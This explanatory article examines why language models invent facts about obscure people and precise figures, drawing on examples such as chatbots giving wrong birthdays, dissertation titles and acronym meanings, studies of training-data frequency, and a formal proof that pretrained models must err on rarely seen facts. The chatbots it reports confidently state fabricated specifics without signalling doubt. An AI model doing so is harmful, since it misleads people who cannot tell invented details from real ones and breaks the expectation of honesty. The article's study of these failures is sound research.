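# Why language models invent facts about obscure people and precise financial figures

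## Confident answers to questions about obscure facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and write their replies one small piece at a time. They are mostly right about well-known subjects, but when asked about a little-known person, a small company or an exact figure, they sometimes give a specific but false answer in the same confident tone as a correct one. Researchers usually call this "hallucination", a term that also covers many other kinds of error.

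In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking language models about Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title without searching the web.

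| Source of the answer | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| The real dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

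Later, in November 2025, the same researchers asked three chatbots what the abbreviation "PGGB" stands for, and they reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots asked for context or said it didn't know.

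Newer models do better, though unevenly. Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on the researcher's own biography and found that several invented nothing. These included the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had made up meanings for PGGB a few months before. One biography is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can avoid inventing facts about one obscure subject and still invent them about another.

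Larger tests show fast progress. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, found that the best models answered its hard factual questions correctly only slightly more often than incorrectly. It has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the harder set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the leading model in December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

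### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a specific false claim that a model makes up and states as fact. The three birthdays fit this definition. Each is an exact but incorrect date, and they differ between attempts, which suggests that the model was not repeating a date from its training text.

"Hallucination" is too loose a word for confident false answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Many papers also counted replies in which the model admitted doubt. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate such replies from confident errors, and four had done so in their own work.

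"Confabulation", a common alternative to "hallucination", has two conflicting meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used in generating the text. For example, a model sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. Kim and colleagues use the word only for questions that a model gets wrong under every phrasing and setting they try, which would exclude the sotorasib example.

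Several other errors can look like fabrications but arise differently. A model may repeat a mistake that people made first. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) traced false claims back to collections of training text. When models recommended software packages that do not exist, the false names often already appeared in that text. When models gave the wrong colleges for US senators, the text often contained the right ones. The paper uses "fabrication" only where the text contained neither the right claim nor the wrong one. That narrower sense is hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders can seldom search their training text. The broader definition includes any wrong college that the model did not copy from anywhere, whether or not the training text contained the right one.

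Reasoning errors are another kind of mistake, because the model has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and two other assistants gave answers as high as 7. The models lacked a way of counting letters. A later DeepSeek model, which spells the word out step by step, gets the correct answer, 1.

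A model can also be wrong because a fact it learned correctly has gone out of date. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats such claims, like the name of a chief executive who has since left, as a separate type.

The last group consists of misreadings of a supplied document. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model summarising an article that reports that a company called TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. The model writes that TechCorp exceeded expectations. Another of their examples, unlike this one, concerns what a model can recall. With no document to consult, the model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

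A model can invent a figure even when it has been given a document to work from. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) includes a test that asks for a value the supplied document does not contain, so a model that answers with a number has made it up.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *next-token prediction*, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. After "The capital of France is", the model should give "Paris" nearly all the probability.

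Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next word well across a huge body of text, and the result is a *base model*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text provides examples of fluent language but doesn't label statements as true or false. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model tends to continue with a date, because dates follow such words in ordinary writing.

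*Post-training* is the later stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, people's preferences between replies, or rewards for doing a task well. A base model might follow a question with another question, as an exam paper does, whereas an assistant will normally try to answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training.

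A *token probability* is the probability that the model assigned to a piece of text it wrote. The "03" in a birthday looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 4% or 99%. Token probability differs from confidence stated in words, such as "I am certain". It is also an imperfect measure of doubt about a fact because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing.

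*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, 70% of them are right. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but it will be wrong 364 times in 365 if it has to name one.

An *abstention* is a reply that declines to give the fact, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. The birthday prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it, but DeepSeek-V3 did not abstain in any of its three attempts.

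### Why names and exact figures are the clearest cases

A language model cannot work out a birthday it has never read, no matter how skilled it is with language, because birthdays follow no pattern. Spelling does follow patterns, so a model that has read enough English can spell words it has rarely met. OpenAI compares the problem to training an algorithm on photographs of pets. With millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", the algorithm can learn to tell them apart. If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, it will make errors however advanced it is, because nothing in the picture determines the date.

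Models rarely get country capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, however, even though these facts are as hard to deduce as obscure ones, because the training text repeats them many times. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make errors on facts that lack this repetition, such as a date that appears in only one obituary, and they prove that a well-fitted base model must have some minimum error rate on such facts.

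The number of plausible wrong answers also matters. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and any of these dates fits the sentence equally well. A revenue figure of a given order of magnitude has 900 possible values to three significant digits. A company's revenue is often close to the previous year's, which may help a model get the size roughly right. But a figure of the right size with the wrong digits is harder for a reader to catch than an absurd one.

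Questions about such facts also call for a precise form of answer. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true of Kalai's birthday, but it doesn't answer a request for a day and a month. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in a written exam, often with an answer more specific than anything the student knows. The dissertation answers show that a model can supply much of the form without knowing the fact. All three give a well-known university, a year and a believable title about learning or algorithms, which is the right field. GPT-4o had the right university and missed the year by one. Two of the PGGB answers fit the four letters exactly. Claude's has no word beginning with B, but its detail about the stock exchange makes it sound researched.

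### Three things to explain

When a model gives a false birthday, there are three problems: it cannot produce the right date, it gives a date anyway, and it does not warn the reader that the date may be wrong. Each problem has its own causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Rarity in the training text is the obvious reason for a model to lack a fact, but it may not be the only one. The title of a published work usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page and other people's references, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may store titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. The two causes are difficult to tell apart from outside the model. Kim and colleagues do it by rewording the question, and find that about ten rewordings give fairly stable results. A right answer to any rewording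 shows that the model had the knowledge in some usable form, but if every answer is wrong, the model may either lack the fact or fail to retrieve it.

A language model that can't recall a fact can abstain instead of guessing. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The two models recalled about the same number of facts, but the newer one guessed far less often when it couldn't recall the answer. Small models can also abstain. In the December 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model by current standards, had one of the three lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, so a model that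 can recall few facts can still score well by abstaining.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) observe in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that fluent answers do not in themselves convey certainty. The underlying probabilities could in principle supply it, and the same researchers find that those of base models are often well calibrated, even when measured by the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. Post-training has often damaged that calibration in the assistants people use. A confidently worded falsehood therefore gives the reader, as Kim and colleagues put it, "no cue to check it". Someone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday only once would have come away with a date, without the sign of a problem that asking three times would have given them.

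## How often a fact must appear in training before a model can recall it

No fixed number of appearances guarantees that a model will learn a fact. A model gradually becomes more likely to answer correctly as a fact appears more often in its training text, and large models seem to need fewer appearances than small ones. Researchers measured this in 2022 and have since found the same pattern in much newer models. But the explanation has changed, because the best models now seem to store many rare facts that they often fail to recall when asked.

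### Counting the documents behind a fact

Frequency is hard to measure because people can word the same fact in many ways. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This measure is rough, since only 33% of the 300 matching documents they read, one per trivia question, contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information.

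The number of relevant documents in the training data predicted accuracy on trivia questions well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so rare questions do not seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that frequency is a cause of recall. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a handful of appearances helps.

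When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents that mentioned either one. A model may therefore be unable to give a person's birthday even after training on thousands of documents that mention the person, if very few of them include the date.

Most developers do not publish their training text, so outsiders need a substitute measure of how often a fact appears in it. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views. They built a test called PopQA from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They sampled facts from 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, and used templates to turn them into about 14,000 questions.

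A version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 35% of the PopQA questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, so more than tripling the size hardly helped. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since a name often hints at a country and "red" is a reasonable answer to many questions about colour.

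### The same pattern in newer models

The training text of the OLMo family of models is public, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared these counts with OLMo's recall at six points in training. Frequency strongly predicted recall across languages, and the link was already visible early in training.

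*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) also supports the importance of pairs. It measured how consistently models represent the relation between a subject and an object, such as a company and its chief executive. This consistency had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two appeared together in training, compared with 0.66 for the subject's overall frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Far fewer joint appearances were enough for two models with 6 or 7 billion parameters than for one with a billion, although three models are too few to settle the effect of size.

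*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for commercial models. Li asked 201 models 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. For some questions, the model had to name a computer scientist's research area and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Recognition rose steadily with how often the scientist's work had been cited.

| Citations | Researchers | Average share of models that recognised them |
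|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 36 | 7% |
| 100–499 | 78 | 16% |
| 500–999 | 47 | 24% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 111 | 38% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 41 | 52% |
| 10,000 or more | 32 | 59% |

Li also found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to an open model's score. The gain was smallest on the most obscure questions, at only about 2 points. This is partly an artifact of the method, because Li used models' own answers to sort the questions by difficulty. At a given size, models released in 2026 recalled about as much as those from 2023, even though the newer models were much better at reasoning.

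Extending BLOOM's trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Li roughly estimates that GPT-5.5, one of the largest models in the test, has 5 trillion parameters, or 200,000 times fewer. The forecast is based on only one family of models, but Li's results support the idea that making models larger is a slow way to teach them rare facts.

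A model can recall fewer facts about obscure entities without fabricating much more. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), the share of known facts that GPT-5.4 supplied fell from 39% for the most popular entities to 24% for the least popular, but the share of its own statements that were correct only fell from 79% to 76%. Factual accuracy fell more in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), where GPT-5 wrote longer texts about places and other entities. It scored 0.74–0.88 for popular entities and 0.50–0.63 for rare ones.

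### How a fact gets stored

Each time a fact appears in pretraining, the model's parameters change, usually slightly, so that the right words become more probable in that context. Later training on other text can undo a single change, but repetition strengthens the association.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on biographies of invented people. They chose every detail at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possible dates contains about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A full profile, which adds birthplace, university, subject, employer and gender, contains about 48 bits, excluding the name.

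Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

Real models forget facts long before they reach that limit, and other text in the training data may be one reason. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. When useful facts appeared 100 times each, the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. When they appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of a model trained on 100 appearances without the useless text. Labelling the useful passages, as a web address labels a Wikipedia article, reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. A model may therefore be more likely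 to recall a fact from a reliable site than one that appears equally often on scattered low-quality pages.

Many real facts appear far fewer than 100 times. Kalai and colleagues base part of their proof on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples.

Varied wording matters as well as repetition. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained repeatedly on a single version of a biography may be able to recite it but still fail almost every question about it. Different wordings make it easier for the model to connect the person with the fact instead of memorising a sentence. *LMEnt* (2025), which traced facts through a model's training text, found that the model was more accurate when passages explicitly mentioned both entities in a fact. It also found that frequency alone did not determine which facts the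 model learned or forgot, and that when a fact first appeared in training may also matter.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this learning step by step, again with invented biographies. Their model first learned general patterns, such as which universities were common. Its performance then stopped improving for a while, and this pause lasted longer when the data contained more people. During the pause, the model developed the internal connections that let it use a person's name to look up their details. It began to learn facts about individuals only after that. When some people appeared more often than others, the pause was shorter, but the model learned about the rarer people more slowly.

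Before the model had learned about any individuals, it predicted an unknown person's details from the general pattern, which is the best a model can do without information about that person. Once it started to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident false predictions about people who were not in its training data. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so its probabilities gave some indication of which group a person belonged to. The model was tiny by current standards, with 44 million parameters, but the experiments suggest that false answers about unfamiliar people are a by-product of learning to recall real people.

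### Stored facts that a model cannot retrieve

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model never stored from facts it stored but couldn't retrieve. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test storage, researchers gave the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions about the fact, two in each direction, with different wordings. For example, to recall that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model had to name the club when given the band and the band when given the club. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model was right more than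 half the time on all four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first ("thinking"). For Gemini 3 Pro, popularity affected recall much more than storage.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least viewed fifth |
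|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled immediately, of those stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled with thinking, of those stored | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Of the four Google Gemma 3 models that the researchers tested, the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, had failed to store 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, had failed to store 23%.

These figures probably overstate how many obscure facts models store in general. Even a little-read Wikipedia page is a prominent source in training data, unlike a local obituary or a small company's accounts. The test for storage is also easier to pass, since it requires one success and the test for recall requires four. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the passages, but the passages averaged over 100 words and may still have contained clues. The effect of thinking is better evidence that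 models have trouble retrieving facts they have stored. In the models built for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall immediately, and far fewer of those they hadn't stored.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a similar gap after fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers. A model's score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its ability to pick the right answer from a list hardly changed. The model apparently still had the facts but produced them less often.

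For many obscure facts, small models show little trace of the answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) took PopQA questions that two such models had answered wrongly with a probability of at least 0.95, and measured where the first token of the correct answer ranked among all the tokens the model could have written. For Mistral-7B, the typical rank was 42, and more than 34% of the correct answers were outside the top 100. For better-known trivia, fewer than 8.3% ranked that low. A low rank doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because another prompt might bring it out. But generating a few more answers to the same prompt is unlikely to produce a correct answer that ranks so low.

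### Medical codes: an apparent exception

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no link between a medical concept's frequency and how often models invented codes for it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms, to phrases in doctors' hospital discharge summaries. Even when the researchers marked the phrases to code, 14–19% of the models' codes did not exist in the current US edition. Rarer concepts did slightly worse, but the correlation between frequency and the rate of invented codes was only −0.04, which means frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation.

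The most likely reason is that Born and colleagues counted how often each term appeared in 100,000 hospital summaries, not how often it appeared with its code in the models' training text. Doctors often write abbreviations such as "MCV", the average size of a patient's red blood cells, but they have little reason to write the SNOMED code next to them. Blood-test abbreviations like this were among the phrases that most often led to invented codes. If recall depends on how often a term and its code appear together, as the work on pairs suggests, the frequency of the term alone should predict very little.

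An academic paper's citation count is a fair estimate of how often its title and authors appear together, because references usually list both. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models who had written various papers and found that the models hallucinated less as citation counts rose, across models and disciplines.

A SNOMED code is a long number whose last digit is a check on the others, so a model that gets just one digit wrong will usually produce a code that doesn't exist. Most of the invented codes failed that check. This explains why there were so many errors, but not why frequency made so little difference. The codes are as arbitrary as birthdays, so repetition should matter more for them.

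Born and colleagues also measured only nonexistent codes, so the correlation leaves out real codes given for the wrong concept. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the marked phrases, it gave the right code 45% of the time, a nonexistent code 14% of the time, and a real code for the wrong concept 41% of the time. Frequency could have a large effect on whether a model finds the right code and still have little effect on how often it invents one.

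Models invented codes slightly more often for highly specific concepts than for general ones, which does fit the usual pattern. Born and colleagues suggest that this is because general codes are more common in training text. Counting how often terms and codes appear together in a public training collection would test that explanation directly.

### What popularity leaves out

Page views and citations measure how well known an entity is, not how often a particular fact about it appears in training data. Li has long tested new models on their knowledge of USTC Hackergame, a hacking contest run by students at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

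Founding dates show the same gap on a larger scale. Among entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got names right 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47%. For the most obscure entities, the figures were 30% and 26%. People mention a famous bridge thousands of times without saying when it opened. Models gave a wrong year in 37–47% of cases but a wrong capital in fewer than 1%. Li attributes this to almost any four-digit number looking plausible as a year.

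Models can also answer incorrectly about popular subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divided questions for Llama 3 8B into three groups by their subjects' page views. The model answered 5% correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. False answers that drew on real associations the model had learned about the subject made up 14% of answers in the most popular group and 1% in the least popular. A warning system that flagged only subjects with low page views would miss these errors in the most popular group.

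Models also recognise some people more reliably than their citation counts suggest. Tri Dao, who created FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up language models, had about 3,000 citations in Li's data, but every model recognised him. Tutorials, documentation and blog posts repeat the names of popular tools and often those of their creators, while a paper with the same number of citations may rarely be mentioned outside other papers' reference lists.

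Shared names make people harder for models to recognise. At similar citation levels, models recognised 45% of researchers with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names. When several people share a name, the training text contains facts about all of them, and a model may not be able to tell which facts belong together. Shared names also caused errors in the study's own data. Several of the highly cited computer scientists whom models failed to recognise had been credited with citations that belonged to people with the same name in chemistry, medicine or atmospheric science.

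## Why a pretrained model must make some errors

More storage doesn't help a model with a fact that its training text never contained. The model could decline to answer, but pretraining teaches it to imitate text in which people usually give answers. Kalai and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that a well-fitted base model must therefore make false statements at some minimum rate, even if its training text contains no errors. They expect the errors in real training text to make the rate higher.

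The proof is difficult because some language models never make an error. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, and neither does one that only recites passages from error-free training text. But both are bad at predicting new text, so pretraining would not produce either. The proof therefore relies on the fact that good predictors' probabilities roughly match how often things occur in real text.

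### Judging statements and producing them

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into valid and false ones, and count abstentions as valid. They then imagine a test called "is it valid?". Half of the statements in the test come from real text, so they are valid, and the other half are randomly selected false ones.

Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E false statements in total, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/E and otherwise rejects it. Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes on this test to the false statements it generates:

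error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The misjudgement rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. V/E is tiny when false statements far outnumber valid ones, as they do for birthdays.

The proof covers two ways to misjudge a statement, one of which is to accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, and the model accepts it only if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/E. Accepted false statements are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the test.

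The other kind of error is to reject a valid statement. Suppose 40% of real text consists of statements to which the model gives probabilities below the threshold. Real text is half of the test, so the model wrongly rejects 20% of the test statements. If the model's output resembles real text, about 40% of that output will also fall below the threshold. There are only V valid statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, so they can't make up much of this 40%, and the rest must be false.

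Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday but must always give a date. There is one true date and 364 false ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test. With δ at zero, Theorem 1 gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%, so the bound is nearly exact.

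The proof does not depend on models writing one word at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, so the same bound would apply to a model that produced whole documents at once. People sometimes blame word-by-word writing for such errors, since a model may write "was born on" before it has a date to give, but Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 version of their paper that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

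### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

The term δ is the difference between the share of real text that the model puts above the threshold and the share of its own output that it puts there. If these shares are 60% and 50%, δ is 0.1.

Pretraining minimises *cross-entropy loss*, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the text that actually occurs. In this example, the model gives too little probability to the statements above the threshold. It could reduce its loss by multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly greater than 1, then rescaling all probabilities so they still sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the loss changes with this multiplier at a rate of exactly δ, ignoring the sign. So if δ is not zero, a small adjustment would make the model a better predictor, and training should find it.

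This argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment. It is also about the average loss over all text of the same kind, but developers train on a finite sample, so some gap may remain.

The requirement is weak, however, because δ measures the gap at only one threshold, while full calibration would require the shares to match at every threshold. Even a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability, true or false, has a δ of zero. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can estimate δ by comparing training passages with passages the model generates.

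### Arbitrary facts and the missing mass

Theorem 1 yields a number only when the misjudgement rate is specified. That rate can be close to zero for spelling and grammar, because they follow rules. Kalai and colleagues get a number by considering facts that follow no rules.

Kalai and colleagues use an *arbitrary-facts model*, in which each question has a set of possible answers and one is chosen at random to be correct, independently of every other question. The training text either answers a question correctly or abstains. Some questions can appear far more often than others. For example, Einstein's birthday comes up more often than a stranger's. They assume each answer can be written in only one way, and expect more errors when there are several.

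Birthdays fit this model well. Annual revenue fits it less well, because the previous year's figure is a clue.

A model can only guess at an arbitrary fact that is absent from its training data. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next question concerns such a fact. Measuring it directly would require knowing every question that might come up, but it can be estimated by the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. The singleton rate used by Kalai and colleagues is the same, except that it doesn't count abstentions.

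Suppose one example is removed from the training data at random. If its fact was a singleton, meaning it appeared only once, that fact is no longer in the data. The singleton rate is therefore the share of examples that would be new to a model trained on all the others, which makes it a good guide to the missing mass, or how often the next question will be new. For a million training examples, the singleton rate is within about 1.1 percentage points of the missing mass with 99% probability, according to a guarantee in Kalai and colleagues' supplement to the proof.

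The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday, and the other two each give the birthday of a different obscure person. Two of the three distinct facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives several reasons to expect some facts to appear only once, even in training text that covers much of the web. The paper also contains an earlier version of the proof. Developers try to remove duplicate pages, and documents such as the minutes of public meetings contain many unremarkable details that nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the fraction of entities that appear exactly once also stays constant as the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, though, because it is a fraction of examples rather than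 entities, and common entities can take up more of the examples.

### The lower bound, with numbers

Theorem 3 applies to any method of training a model on N examples of arbitrary facts. With a probability of at least 99%, the resulting model satisfies:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The third term allows for chance variation in a finite set of examples and shrinks as N grows.

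The answers to unseen questions had no influence on training, so the proof can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training finished. Whichever answers the model accepts or rejects, it will on average misjudge half of the test for these questions. By Theorem 1, the minimum error rate is about twice the misjudgement rate, which makes it close to the missing mass. The singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

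Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2, each birthday has 364 wrong dates, and δ is zero. With a million examples, the third term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, is 117.9/1,000, or about 0.118. With a hundred million, it falls to 145.5/10,000, or about 0.015.

| | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Subtract (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 0.118 | 0.015 |
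| Guaranteed error rate | 0.077, or 7.7% | 0.180, or 18.0% |

With 100,000 examples, the third term is 0.33, so the result is negative and the theorem doesn't guarantee any errors. At the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum error rate approaches 19.5% as the number of examples grows. Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors is therefore slightly too strong, though it is close for large training sets.

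The other half of Theorem 3 concerns how well a calibrated model can do. It says that there is an efficient method of training one, with δ at exactly zero, whose error rate satisfies the following with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(E + 1) + 13/√N

In this formula, E is the largest number of possible wrong answers to any one question. In the birthday example with a million examples, the upper limit is 0.2 − 0.2/365 + 0.013, or 21.2%. With a hundred million, it is 20.1%. With that much data, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%, so a better proof could not raise the minimum by much. Real models don't necessarily use this method, so they have no such upper limit and may do far worse.

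### Which questions the model gets wrong

Kalai and colleagues say that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The two percentages refer to different people. The first counts singletons, people whose birthdays the model has read once, while the errors counted in the proof of Theorem 3 are about people whose birthdays it has never read. The number of singletons matters only because it indicates how common those unseen people are, so the theorem doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong.

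The training method behind the upper limit produces a model that memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear only once. On questions it has not seen, the model abstains at the same rate as real text and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. All of its errors come from these guesses. In the example with ten birthdays, it would recall the birthdays of both obscure people it had read about, but would probably give a false date for a third.

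Large language models fail to reproduce many facts that appear once, or even several times, in their training data. These failures can push the error rate above the minimum in Theorem 3, so a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

The proof also shows why removing every error from the training text and adding many examples of "I don't know" wouldn't eliminate the model's errors. Someone who writes an obituary knows the date of birth, and someone who writes "I don't know" is describing their own ignorance. A model that imitates both learns how often people abstain on a type of question, but their abstentions don't match the gaps in its own training data.

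### Experiments with singletons and miscalibration

Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that largely support the relationship between singletons, calibration and false statements. The experiments tested the 2024 version of the bound, which covers text generated without a prompt and leaves out abstentions.

The experimenters began with bigram models, which choose each word or item using only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records from IMDb. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The experimenters varied the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the records were repeated. As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%.

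An increase of only half the size is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. To separate the two, the experimenters kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some records twice. Doing this for 312 records, about 6% of the training data, halved the rate of false output in some cases. Counting every record twice had no effect because it left all the probabilities unchanged.

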